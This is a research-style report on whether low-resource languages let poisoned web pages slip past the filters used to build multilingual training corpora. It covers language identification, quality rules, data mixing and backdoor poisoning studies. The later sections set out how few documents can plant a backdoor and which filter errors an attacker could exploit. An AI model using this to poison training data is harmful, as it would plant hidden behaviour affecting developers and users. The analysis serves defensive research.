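# Low-resource languages as a weak point in filtering AI training data against poisoning

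## How multilingual training data is filtered, and what a poisoned document must do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, most of it from the public web. Developers collect far more text than they use. A raw crawl is full of menus, spam, gibberish, pornography and duplicates, so they run it through a series of automatic filters before training. They usually build these filters for English first. The same tools are less reliable in many other languages, and for some languages nobody has built them.

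This matters for security because anyone can publish a web page. Someone who wanted to change a model's behavior could plant text where a crawler will find it, in a language the filters handle badly. If what the model learned from that text also affected its English answers, weak filtering in one low-resource language would be a problem for users who don't read that language.

Low-resource languages are those with little digital text and few language tools, regardless of how many people speak them. *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), an interview from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compares Swahili with Welsh. Swahili has 200 million speakers but too little digitized material for models to learn from, while Welsh has far fewer speakers but is much better documented.

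### From web page to training text

Before a Swahili news article can enter a training corpus, a web crawler has to capture it. Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. Developers then exclude some sites by address alone. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes discarding adult sites on a blocklist as one of the first steps in building FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads). Text extraction then removes menus, navigation bars and other page elements, leaving the article as plain text.

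The next step is language identification (LID), which automatically labels each text with its language. The usual tool is a small, fast classifier that gives each page a most likely language and a confidence score. Developers discard pages in languages they do not want, and usually also pages with low scores. This step can remove a larger share of pages than any other. *From Data to Device* (2026), which documents a German-first model for phones, reports that 19 million of an initial 2.3 billion pages, less than 1%, remained after the language filter.

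Deduplication removes copies. FineWeb's version looks for pages that are at least 75% similar and keeps one from each cluster, so an article that fifty sites reprint with small changes may appear only once in the dataset.

Quality filters remove text that looks bad for training. Some are plain rules. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues added three rules of their own, which remove pages where few lines end in punctuation, much of the text repeats, or most lines are very short. Together these rules cut about 22% of the tokens. Other filters are trained classifiers, which can remove much more. To make FineWeb-Edu, the same team had a language model rate 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that another widely used English pipeline, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 2.1%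 of the original pool.

A toxicity filter removes hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful text. C4, an older English corpus, excludes any page that contains a word from a list of bad words. Dolma, a later English corpus, combines rules with trained classifiers. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model with training data in 1,811 languages, trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of pages in each. FineWeb's published recipe includes a blocklist of adult sites but no toxicity classifier.

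What remains goes into the mix. Mixing is less about removing pages than about deciding how often the model sees each language. Left alone, the largest languages would swamp the rest, so many developers use temperature sampling, which shows small languages more often than their share of the text. If language $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, its share of training is

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}}$$

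where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ every language keeps its natural share, and higher values flatten the differences. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) uses the square root of each language's token count, which is the same as $T = 2$. In the first stage of its training Russian, the largest non-English language, gets 4.7% of the tokens and Yiddish, the smallest, gets 0.05%. Under this rule, if one language has 10,000 times as much text as another, it gets only 100 times the training share, which means that a single page in the smaller language carries about 100 times the weight of a page in the larger one. That applies to a poisoned page as much as to any other. (Not everyone does this. The Apertus team kept its multilingual web text at natural frequencies.)

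The steps and their order vary. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi pipeline that runs roughly as above, except that two LID classifiers check each page in turn and a single learned filter at the end rates both educational quality and toxicity. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), an English model, moved the language filter after the quality rules because the language filter was slower. The order of these two steps does not affect which pages remain.

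### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

None of these steps checks why somebody wrote a page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that quality filters are designed to remove poor or unnatural text, not to detect text that an adversary has planted. A toxicity filter may catch planted text, but only if that text is abusive, which it need not be.

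Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change what a model does. The change can be general, such as favouring one car maker over its rival. It can also be a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a language.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor by training a model to switch from English to German whenever a trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the model continued in English. Backdoors are hard to find because ordinary test questions do not contain the trigger, so the model appears normal.

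Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If the planted behaviour is answering in German, and 90 of 100 prompts with the trigger get German answers, the rate is 90%. A model that answers everything in German would score 100% without having a backdoor, so Souly and colleagues also measured how often the model stayed in English when the trigger was absent and, separately, when the prompt contained a similar-looking phrase instead.

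"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in its main pretraining runs. A filter that removes most planted pages but lets a few hundred through may therefore not stop the attack.

### Survival and transfer

A low-resource language is a weak point in the way described above only if the planted text survives filtering and what the model learns from it carries over to English. The second condition is a case of cross-lingual transfer, in which something a model learns in one language affects its behaviour in another.

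If poisoned text gets through the filters but the backdoor doesn't transfer to other languages, the model misbehaves only when people write to it in the language of the poisoned text. That harms those people, and developers who test mainly in English could easily miss it, but English users would notice nothing. If backdoors transfer readily but the filters catch the text, the model never learns the backdoor. Whether poisoned text passes the filters and whether backdoors transfer between languages therefore need separate evidence.

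An attacker who wants to affect English answers can also write the poison in English. Evidence that filters work badly in Javanese, for example, is therefore not enough to show that Javanese is the better route. The same poison would also have to survive filtering more often in Javanese than in English.

Graf and colleagues give a way to make this precise. They break the probability that a planted text ends up in a training corpus into three factors:

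$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{placed}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{placed}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured})$$

The first factor covers getting the text onto a page, the second covers crawling and extraction, and the last covers the filters. Let $s_L$ be the last factor in some low-resource language and $s_E$ the same factor for the same text in English. The language is a weak point in filtering to the extent that $s_L / s_E$ is above 1. Suppose a toxicity filter misses 60% of abusive pages in a small language. If it misses 50% of them in English, the attacker gains a factor of 1.2 by using the small language. If it misses 5% in English, the gain is a factor of 12. A study that reports only the 60% doesn't show how large the gain is.

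Some poisoned text gets through English filters. Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments on real web pages and ran them through an English filtering pipeline like the one used for Olmo 3. The pipeline removed most of the pages, but it made little distinction between planted and ordinary text, and ordinary comments survived only slightly more often than planted ones.

An unreliable filter can block an attacker's pages as well as admit them. A classifier that performs poorly in Javanese may let bad pages through, or it may mislabel good and bad pages alike and discard both. Even without a filter, a poisoned page may be dropped. In the first stage of Apertus's training, the developers kept the best-scoring third of pages in 20 high-resource languages. For the remaining languages, they applied no quality or toxicity filter of their own and kept a random third. At that step, a poisoned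 page in one of the remaining languages had a one-in-three chance of being kept, whatever it contained. In one of the 20 high-resource languages, its chance depended on its score, and could be lower than one in three for clumsy text and higher for fluent text.

A small language might also attract an attacker for reasons other than weak filters. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that few people can check text in such a language by eye, and that tools to help them are scarce. Graf and colleagues add that where little text exists, planted text can more easily make up a large part of it. They raise this mainly as a danger to groups who train non-English models, and it would be a danger even if filters worked equally well in every language.

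### Why an English-only corpus closes the route

All of this applies only when a developer wants text in many languages. FineWeb is an English dataset, limited to pages that an LID classifier scored as English at 0.65 or more. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of all documents met that threshold, and describes a multilingual dataset built from the other 60%. The English threshold would remove the Swahili article before it reached a toxicity filter, so the filter's poor performance in Swahili would not matter.

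Olmo 3 uses the same 0.65 threshold, but its figures suggest that the rules applied before the language filter are the bigger barrier to pages in other languages. Those rules removed 76% of the pool, and the English filter then removed only another 2.5%, presumably because rules tuned to English text had already discarded most pages in other languages.

Some text in other languages still gets into corpora meant to contain only one. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found significant amounts of other languages in nominally English corpora. Even when these make up less than 1% of a large corpus, they amount to hundreds of millions of tokens, and the paper showed that such small amounts help a model work in those languages. The amount varies by corpus. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*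 (2026) reports an audit of much smaller single-language corpora, using a sample of 5,000 lines for each language. The classifier confidently assigned no lines in the English sample to another language, while 1.54% of the lines in the Swahili sample were in English.

Part of the reason is that LID usually gives one label to a whole page, and some pages contain two languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) puts these at about 2% of a corpus of English, German, Spanish and French web text. A corpus meant to be English-only therefore still contains a little text in other languages. For an attacker, though, this stray text is a much poorer route than a pipeline built to collect the target language.

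### What kinds of evidence exist

The most direct evidence on whether a poisoned document would survive filtering comes from tests of the filters. Researchers run a language identification (LID) tool, a quality filter or a toxicity filter on text whose correct label they know, and count the errors. They often report precision, which is the share of documents given a label that should have it, and the false positive rate, which is the share of documents that should not have a label but get it anyway. These tests give clear results for each language, but they use ordinary text that nobody wrote to get past a filter.

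In an audit of a real corpus, people who read the language check a sample of the text that passed the filters. This shows how whole pipelines perform in practice and reveals failures that no benchmark contains. However, auditors can't tell what share of the bad text got through, because they don't see what the filters removed. They also mostly find accidents, such as mislabelled pages and machine-generated junk, so any conclusion about deliberate poisoning is an inference.

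Only the translation experiment by Wang and colleagues tested both survival through filtering and transfer to other languages, which makes it the closest match to the full claim. They planted altered sentence pairs in the data for one pair of languages, checked whether these would pass common filters, trained a translation system on them, and then looked for the planted behaviour in other languages, including English. But translation systems learn from matched sentences, which are filtered differently from the web pages used to train chatbots.

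Most of the evidence on transfer between languages in chatbots comes from fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows pretraining on web-scale text. *TuBA* (2024) is one such experiment, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, includes another. The researchers put the poison directly into the training set, so the results don't show whether it would survive filtering. The share of poisoned examples can also be large. It was one in ten in the review's experiment, which used English and Chinese, neither of them a low-resource language. Published results on transfer also conflict.

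Pretraining experiments most closely resemble the case of a planted web page, because the poison is a tiny part of a very large body of text. They are also expensive, and few exist. Souly and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch to learn how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in one language would appear in another.

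## Tests of language identification on web text

Language identification is usually the first filter that treats a Javanese page differently from an English one. A page labeled "Javanese" joins the Javanese corpus and goes through whatever filters the developers have for that language. If the same page is labeled "Indonesian", it goes through the Indonesian filters instead.

### How the tools classify text

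Most LID tools identify a language by short runs of characters, called n-grams, rather than by grammar or meaning. "Banana", for example, contains four three-letter runs: *ban*, *ana*, *nan* and *ana* again. Every language has its own common runs. In Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, *atti* and *akka* are among the most frequent four-letter runs, so a page full of them is probably Oromo.

*Compact Language Detector 2* (Sites, 2013) describes CLD2, one of the older tools, from Google. For each four-letter sequence, CLD2 lists the few languages in which the sequence is most likely and its log probability in each. It adds these up over the page and picks the language with the highest total. If only one supported language uses a script, as with Greek and Thai, CLD2 identifies the language from the script alone. Sites trained the tool on hand-picked web pages plus material from over 100 million more,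 and designed it for pages of at least 200 characters. He warns that it is not meant for very short text or lists of names. Its successor, CLD3, feeds n-gram frequencies into a small neural network and covers about 100 languages.

For large corpora the most common choice is now fastText, a general text classifier that anyone can train on their own data. In fastText every word and n-gram has a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The classifier averages the vectors on a page into a single vector $h$, multiplies $h$ by a weight vector $w_\ell$ for each language $\ell$, and turns the results into probabilities:

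$$P(\ell \mid \text{page}) = \frac{e^{\,w_\ell \cdot h}}{\sum_k e^{\,w_k \cdot h}}$$

The classifier labels a text with the language it gives the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence score. OpenLID and GlotLID are both fastText classifiers. They differ mainly in their training text and in how many languages they cover, about 200 for OpenLID and about 2,000 for GlotLID (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026, *OpenLID-v3*). The developers of FineWeb2 used GlotLID. HPLT, a European project that publishes multilingual corpora, uses OpenLID.

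The probabilities always add up to 1 across the languages a tool supports, so text in an unsupported language, or text that isn't language at all, still gets a label. The usual remedy is to mark a text as undetermined if its top probability falls below a threshold, as *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) does. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a threshold of 0.5 cut GlotLID's average false positive rate from 0.15% to 0.07%, but also lost some correctly labelled text. A threshold doesn't catch every error, because a classifier can be confident and wrong. HPLT also discarded labels with scores below 0.5, yet Fedorova and colleagues report that some labels still collected large amounts of code, broken characters and text in unsupported languages. They call these labels "trash bins", and one in the third HPLT release was Ligurian, a small language of northwestern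 Italy.

Training data for rare languages is also a problem. Translators have put at least parts of the Bible into more than a thousand languages, and for many of these little else exists in digital form. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) note in *CommonLID* that once a tool covers more than a few hundred languages, most of its training data for the small ones is religious. GlotLID's developers used Bible translations and Jehovah's Witnesses publications alongside Wikipedia, news and storybooks. They mostly avoided crawled web pages because the language labels on such pages are unreliable. As a result, GlotLID has to recognise forum posts and shop listings in languages for which its training data may contain only scripture.

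### Why a low error rate can still give a bad corpus

Papers on LID usually report an F1 score, which combines precision with recall. Recall is the share of the documents in a language that the tool finds. If precision is $P$ and recall is $R$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 50%, F1 is 64%, while the ordinary average would be 70%. Researchers usually report F1 on a scale from 0 to 100 and average it over languages, so that a small language counts as much as a large one.

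Precision depends on how common the language is in the text that the tool has to sort. Suppose a crawl has 100 million pages, 1,000 of them in a small language, and the tool correctly labels 95% of those, or 950 pages. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, the tool also puts the label on about 100,000 of the other pages. Precision is then 950 out of roughly 101,000, or just under 1%. With a false positive rate of 0.006%, there are about 6,000 wrong labels and precision rises to about 14%, so most of the corpus is still in the wrong language. To make half the corpus correct, the tool could mislabel only about one in 100,000 of the other pages.

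Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula. If a share $x$ of the crawl is in the language, and the tool has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{x\,r}{x\,r + (1-x)\,f}$$

On a test set with equal amounts of every language, a low-resource language's share of the text, $x$, is far larger than on the web, which makes the same tool look much better.

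Both false positive rates in the example are averages that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured for GlotLID: 0.1% over 76 widely supported languages and 0.006% over 1,351. One tool's rates can differ this much because a false positive rate also depends on what the other documents are. A test set with hundreds of unrelated languages contains mostly easy cases. For a real crawl, the important rate is the one on close relatives of the small language and on the languages most common on the web, especially English. The example therefore shows the rough scale of the problem, but it can't be used to predict the precision for any particular language.

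Kargaran and colleagues show that the accuracy of a language label depends on the mix of languages in the text. On a balanced test set, 91% of the sentences that GlotLID labelled as Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, were Dzongkha. They then multiplied the test data for several languages, including the closely related Tibetan, by 100 to imitate the uneven amounts of text on the web. The number of Tibetan sentences mislabelled as Dzongkha rose from 103 to 10,300, and the share of Dzongkha labels that were correct fell to 9%. For Spanish, the share of correct labels rose from 34% to 99% because the test set now contained much more real Spanish.

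### The thousand-language crawl of 2020

Caswell and colleagues at Google ran into this problem while trying to build a web corpus in 1,000 languages. They trained CLD3-type models on up to 1,629 language varieties, and the largest model had a median F1 of 97.9 in tests. They then ran a 224-language model, which had a median F1 of 96.8, on about 100 billion web documents. As a precaution, they kept only sentences whose language label matched that of the whole document.

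For most of the languages, the output was close to useless. The team asked fluent speakers, or speakers of a closely related language, to check samples. The median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%. The share was 1% for Zhuang, 2% for Swiss German and 5% for Oromo, but 98.8% for Divehi, which has its own script.

Much of the mislabeled text was junk, and the kind of junk varied by label. Badly converted PDFs made up 91% of the text labeled Varhadi, and web code made up 93% of the text labeled Dimli. Half of the sentences labeled Oromo were English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because *essa* is a very common sequence of letters in Oromo.

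Other errors came from related languages. Nigerian Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English, and English is so much more common online, that English mislabeled as Pidgin outnumbers real Pidgin. A tool may also confuse a language it doesn't support with a related one that it does. The Google model supported Kazakh and Kyrgyz only in the Cyrillic alphabet. Some people write both in Arabic script, which Uyghur also uses, and the model had no correct label for those pages. Most of the text it labeled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz.

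Newer tools still make this mistake. The second version of OpenLID covered Serbian only in Cyrillic, although many Serbs write in the Latin alphabet, so it labelled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian. Fedorova and colleagues added Latin-script Serbian to the third version, along with a label for text that is not language. In a small test on Twitter users from the region, the share of non-Bosnian users that OpenLID labelled as Bosnian fell from 80% to 23%, which is still far too high for a clean corpus. Wider coverage helps, and was one of the reasons for building GlotLID, but even 2,000 labels leave out most of the world's languages.

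The 2020 figures describe one company's models from before OpenLID and GlotLID existed, so the 5.5% is not a measure of current corpora. Caswell and colleagues had already found partial remedies. Checking sentences against lists of known words raised the median precision to about 50%, and a larger neural network also trained on the noisy crawl raised it to 71%. Precision for the creole of Guinea-Bissau stayed at 0% under every method. The creole is related to both a very common language (Portuguese) and an unsupported one (Papiamentu).

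### CommonLID

The best recent evidence comes from CommonLID, a benchmark of web text labelled by more than eighty volunteers, mostly native speakers who work on language technology. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues took documents from two Common Crawl snapshots, one from 2024 and one from 2025, and from MADLAD-400, an earlier multilingual web corpus. Volunteers chose a language they knew, read documents that a tool had assigned to it, and highlighted the parts that were in that language. The team then split the text into lines and removed very short lines, as well as lines labelled as another language that an automatic check classified as English.

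This left 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, with an average length of 216 characters. Uzbek has 43,189 lines and 78 varieties have more than 100 lines, but four have only one. Only 12.9% of the lines that volunteers labelled had more than one annotator. Annotators disagreed on 3.2% of those lines, and more than half of the disagreements were about which kind of Arabic a line was in.

The team ran eight tools on this set and on five others. One of these, FLORES+, contains professional translations of about 1,000 sentences from Wikimedia articles and is much cleaner than web text. Besides the tools already described, the team tested the fastText classifier from Meta's translation project NLLB, AfroLID for African languages, Google's FUN-LangID, and pyFranc, which was trained on the Declaration of Human Rights. The table gives each tool's average F1 over the languages it covers, with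 the number of languages in brackets.

| Tool | FLORES+ | CommonLID |
|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) |
| fastText (NLLB) | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) |
| GlotLID | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) |
| CLD3 | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) |
| pyFranc | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) |
| AfroLID | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) |

All eight tools do worse on CommonLID. GlotLID drops from 96.5 to 68.6. CLD2, the oldest of the Google tools, scores highest, perhaps because Sites trained it on web pages, though it also covers fewer of the difficult languages. If unsupported languages count as zero, GlotLID leads with 60.4 and CLD2 falls to 49.5.

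GlotLID labelled an English line of football tags as Banjar, a language of Indonesia, and a French line that mentioned Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho. These errors are easy to understand because the lines consist mostly of names. A whole page would have contained more evidence of the language. Corpora such as FineWeb2 and HPLT label whole documents, so scores on single lines probably understate LID's accuracy in those pipelines.

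Other factors also make the 28-point difference an imperfect measure of how much harder web text is. The two averages cover different languages, and a variety with one line in CommonLID counts as much as Uzbek, which has 43,189. Some labels also overlap (there is one for Arabic in general and another for Modern Standard Arabic), so a tool can lose points for a defensible answer. In *What Language is This?*, Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) scored their own tool, UniLID, in a way that allows for such overlaps, and found that it labelled 86% of CommonLID correctly. However, that figure is a share of lines, so it mostly reflects the languages with a lot of text.

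A developer could also ask a large language model what language a page is in. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on 15,000 samples from the combined test sets. GPT-5, the strongest of the four, came close to GlotLID on the 76 widely supported languages, with an F1 of 91.8 against 93.5. On African languages, its F1 was 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6, and its false positive rate was 0.29% against 0.05%. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the combined test sets include a lot of Bible text, which GlotLID had trained on. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. Still, GPT-5 was weakest in the languages where a second check would be most useful, and running it over billions of pages would cost far more than running a small classifier.

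CommonLID acknowledges as a limitation that it used existing LID tools to find candidate documents, because it was impractical to have speakers of small languages search random web pages for text in their language. Text that all the tools missed therefore never reached an annotator, and the benchmark leans towards the kinds of writing that the tools already recognise. Three of these tools were also among the eight tested. For small languages, real recall on the web is probably lower than CommonLID suggests.

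### Which errors would help a poisoner

An attacker could benefit from language identification errors if an English page were mislabeled as being in a small language. The page would then skip the English filters and go through weaker ones, or none. The attack also wouldn't depend on cross-lingual transfer, because the model would be learning from English text.

Errors of this kind are concentrated under the labels of small languages. Meister and colleagues found that 32.5% of UniLID's false positives fell under a group of labels that accounted for only 3.8% of the test lines. Nearly all of these labels were for languages with little training text. This happens because the tool's statistics for such a language stay vague and so give moderate probability to text in many other languages.

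Even when most of a corpus is mislabeled, a given page may have little chance of ending up in it. In the base-rate example, 99% of the pages under the small-language label are wrong, yet a page in another language has only a 0.1% chance of getting that label. An attacker who relied on accidental mislabeling would have to plant about 250,000 English pages to get 250 of them under one particular label (250 was enough in the main pretraining runs by Souly and colleagues). The chance of landing under any wrong label is higher, since the rates add up over hundreds of labels, but many of these pages would fail a later check. When Caswell and colleagues filtered their supposed Oromo text with a list of Oromo words, they removed 99% of it, and the share that was actually Oromo rose from 5% to 78%. FineWeb2's developers also use word lists and separate confidence thresholds to clean up after LID.

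An attacker who writes the poison in the small language, by contrast, wants LID to work, because the page has to get the right label to enter the corpus. The relevant measure is therefore recall. Meister and colleagues describe LID as often near perfect for languages with plenty of text, but it clearly isn't for small ones. When Fedorova and colleagues tested GlotLID on Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian, three small languages of Italy, its average recall was 75%. If a tool finds nearly all English pages but only three quarters of the pages in a small language, the ratio $s_L/s_E$ from the previous section is about 0.75 at this step. LID on its own would make the small language a slightly worse route than English.

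Developers who try to clean up small-language corpora can lower recall further. Fedorova and colleagues tested a stricter rule that keeps a text only if OpenLID and GlotLID give it the same label. The rule cut the false positive rate on the Italian set from about 1% to 0.4%, but it also removed 45% of the Venetian samples. On the Twitter data from Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia, the two tools never gave the same label, so the rule kept nothing. HPLT has adopted this rule for its fourth release. It would remove much of an attacker's Venetian text, along with an equal share of legitimate Venetian text.

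A mislabeled page can still end up in another language's corpus. The tools confuse Venetian mostly with Italian, so a pipeline that collects both might well put a poisoned Venetian page in the Italian corpus. The page would then go through the filters for a much larger language, which the attacker presumably wanted to avoid.

Wrong labels can also reduce the effect of a poisoned page that gets into the corpus. Under the square-root mixing rule ($T = 2$), if mislabelled pages make a language's corpus 100 times its proper size, the corpus gets ten times its proper share of training, so each page in it counts for a tenth as much. A developer who finds that nearly all of a sample is in the wrong language may also drop the language.

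As with other filter tests, none of these benchmarks contains text written to deceive a classifier. Meister and colleagues replaced characters at random, and fastText still identified the language of 89% of the samples when a quarter of the characters had been replaced, but this is weak evidence of how it would handle deliberate deception. Wang and colleagues did run LID on poisoned sentences in their translation experiment. An attacker who writes in the small language may not need to deceive the tool. Long, fluent text is closer to FLORES+ than to the stray lines in CommonLID, so for the larger of these languages the tools would probably label it correctly more often than the CommonLID scores suggest.

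## How quality filters are adapted to languages other than English

Quality filters run after language identification (LID), and many settings that work in English don't suit other languages. A limit on average word length set for English, for example, is too loose for Chinese, whose words have fewer characters, and too strict for German, whose words have more.

Many earlier multilingual corpora used one set of rules for every language. A pipeline designed for a single language can do better, but nobody can design a thousand of them by hand. FineWeb2 is an attempt to automate the work with a pipeline that calculates the settings for each language from statistics on that language. Penedo and colleagues published the experiments behind these settings.

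### A confidence threshold for each language

The first setting is the confidence score that a page needs to keep its language label. Two earlier multilingual corpora, mC4 and CC-100, used the same threshold for every language, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively. But scores tend to be lower for some languages, especially those with a close relative that confuses the classifier. FineWeb2 therefore sets each threshold from the scores of all the documents with that label:

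$$t = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median} - \sigma\}\}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A language with a median score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 has a threshold of 0.85. The other two numbers, 0.3 and 0.9, are the lowest and highest thresholds allowed.

For Swahili, the formula gives the lower limit of 0.3, because the median score of documents labeled Swahili is only 0.186 and subtracting the standard deviation lowers it further. This threshold removes 64% of the documents. For Russian, the formula gives the upper limit of 0.9, which removes less than 5%. A low threshold therefore doesn't by itself mean that poisoned text can easily get into a language's training data.

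To check the formula, the team filtered text in nine languages at a range of thresholds, trained a model on each result, and compared the models' benchmark scores. In seven languages the formula's value fell inside the best-scoring range or within a hair of it. For Chinese it was too low, and for Hindi too high. The best Hindi models came from removing 5% to 10% of the documents, while the formula removes more than 20%. (The differences were small, with aggregate scores of 9.8% at the best thresholds and 9.3% to 9.5% near the formula's.)

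### Stop-word lists

Stop words are a language's most common words, such as "the" and "of" in English. A page with almost none of them is probably a menu, a table or text in another language. English pipelines often require at least two stop words per page, and FineWeb2 applies that rule to every language.

To make the lists, the pipeline counts the words in each language's Wikipedia, or in GlotLID's training text if the language has no Wikipedia. It drops numbers and symbols and keeps every word above a frequency threshold. If fewer than eight words remain, it lowers the threshold.

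The stop-word rule failed badly for Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers and little text online. After language filtering, the Dagbani corpus held 2 terabytes, nearly as much as Mandarin has in the finished dataset, and most of it was English and German. The rule should have removed this text but removed very little, because the list of Dagbani stop words was full of English ones. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy English articles to translate later, and the pipeline had counted words in the untranslated text when building the list.

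Penedo and colleagues cleaned the Wikipedias by removing reference sections, articles in the wrong script, and articles that the classifier confidently labeled as English. With the new list, the rule removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text. They suggest that the untranslated articles may also explain the wrong labels, since developers often train language identification tools on Wikipedia. If so, two seemingly independent filters were failing for the same reason, so the second gave much less protection than it seemed to.

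### Carrying English rules over to other languages

Other rules set numerical limits on things like word length, punctuation and repetition. Penedo and colleagues compared five ways of finding the right limit for a new language:

- use the English limit unchanged;
- put the limit as many standard deviations from the mean as it is in English;
- remove the same share of text as the English limit removes in English;
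- remove exactly 10% of a reference text;
- scale the English limit by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

In the second method, if $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, the limit for language $L$ is

$$t_L = \mu_L + \frac{t_E - \mu_E}{\sigma_E}\,\sigma_L$$

where $E$ stands for English. Suppose an English rule rejects pages whose average word is longer than 10 characters, and English pages have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The limit is then five standard deviations above the mean. In a language with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5, it becomes 14.5 characters.

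The team calculated limits from both Wikipedia and crawled text, and tested the rules in three groups. Each group had seven or eight settings, including no filtering. Testing all 23 settings in nine languages took 207 models, each trained on 29 billion tokens. The team ranked the settings by benchmark score within each language, averaged the ranks over the languages, and chose the setting with the lowest average rank in each group.

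| Rules | Chosen method | Average rank | Rank with no filtering | Text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line endings and line length | Remove 10% of Wikipedia | 3.00 | 7.00 | 40% |
| Word length and non-alphabetic words | Same share as in English, measured on Wikipedia | 3.22 | 6.33 | 47% |
| Repetition | Same distance from the mean, measured on crawled text | 2.22 | 6.22 | 26% |

Filtering clearly helped, and for repetition the unchanged English limits ranked about fourth on average. The team never trained models with the English limits for the other two groups. They skipped any setting where a single rule removed more than 75% of the text in at least one language, or where the rules removed nothing, and this excluded the English limits in both groups. A developer who applies English rules to every language may therefore remove almost all the text in some of them.

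This evidence comes from testing small models, with 1.46 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. The benchmarks covered reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense. The team chose 84 of 197 benchmarks, mainly because their scores rose steadily and with little noise early in training. None of the 84 tested for harmful behavior, so a filter could admit planted pages without lowering the models' scores.

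Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, including some that weren't used to design the pipeline. But even the smallest of the 14, Swahili, has 1.2 million documents in the corpus. For most of the other languages in FineWeb2, nobody has checked whether the automatic settings work well.

### Word lists for low-resource languages

Because even a rare labeling error can swamp a small language's corpus, Penedo and colleagues added another filter for low-resource languages only. It looks for words that are common in the language and uncommon elsewhere. For a word $w$ and a language $L$, they define

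$$\text{affinity}(w, L) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ in } L}{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ in all languages}}$$

and put the word on the list if its affinity is above 0.85. A word that appears 90 times in Bavarian text and 10 times in all other languages together has an affinity of 0.9, so it goes on the Bavarian list.

The team counted a document as contamination if it contained no word from its language's list. Most of the roughly 1,900 languages had very little contamination, but about a third of the languages had more than 10%, and for these the pipeline removed the documents without a listed word. Some lists, such as the one for Nigerian Pidgin, were so short that genuine text could contain none of their words, so the pipeline also kept pages whose web address pointed to the language or its region.

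Native speakers then checked random samples of 2,000 documents in three languages. Gilaki is a language of northern Iran.

| Language | Precision before | Precision after | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

Penedo and colleagues describe the gain as almost 30% for some languages, though the largest in these results is about 25 percentage points. Afterward, the Bavarian data is good, but the Moroccan Arabic data is very poor. FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents as Moroccan Arabic, but if the audit's precision holds for all of them, only about 100,000 are actually in that language.

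The last column matters most for a poisoned page that really is in the small language. Such a page would nearly always pass the filter, since it needs only one listed word. The filter is far more effective at stopping pages in other languages that were mislabeled as the small language. The Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic figures are rough because those samples contained only about 42 and 35 genuine documents.

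### What FineWeb2 contains

The finished corpus holds 20 terabytes of text in about 5 billion documents, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2013 and April 2024. It covers 1,868 language-script pairs. Each pair is one language in one writing system, so Standard Arabic in Arabic script and in Latin letters would count as two pairs.

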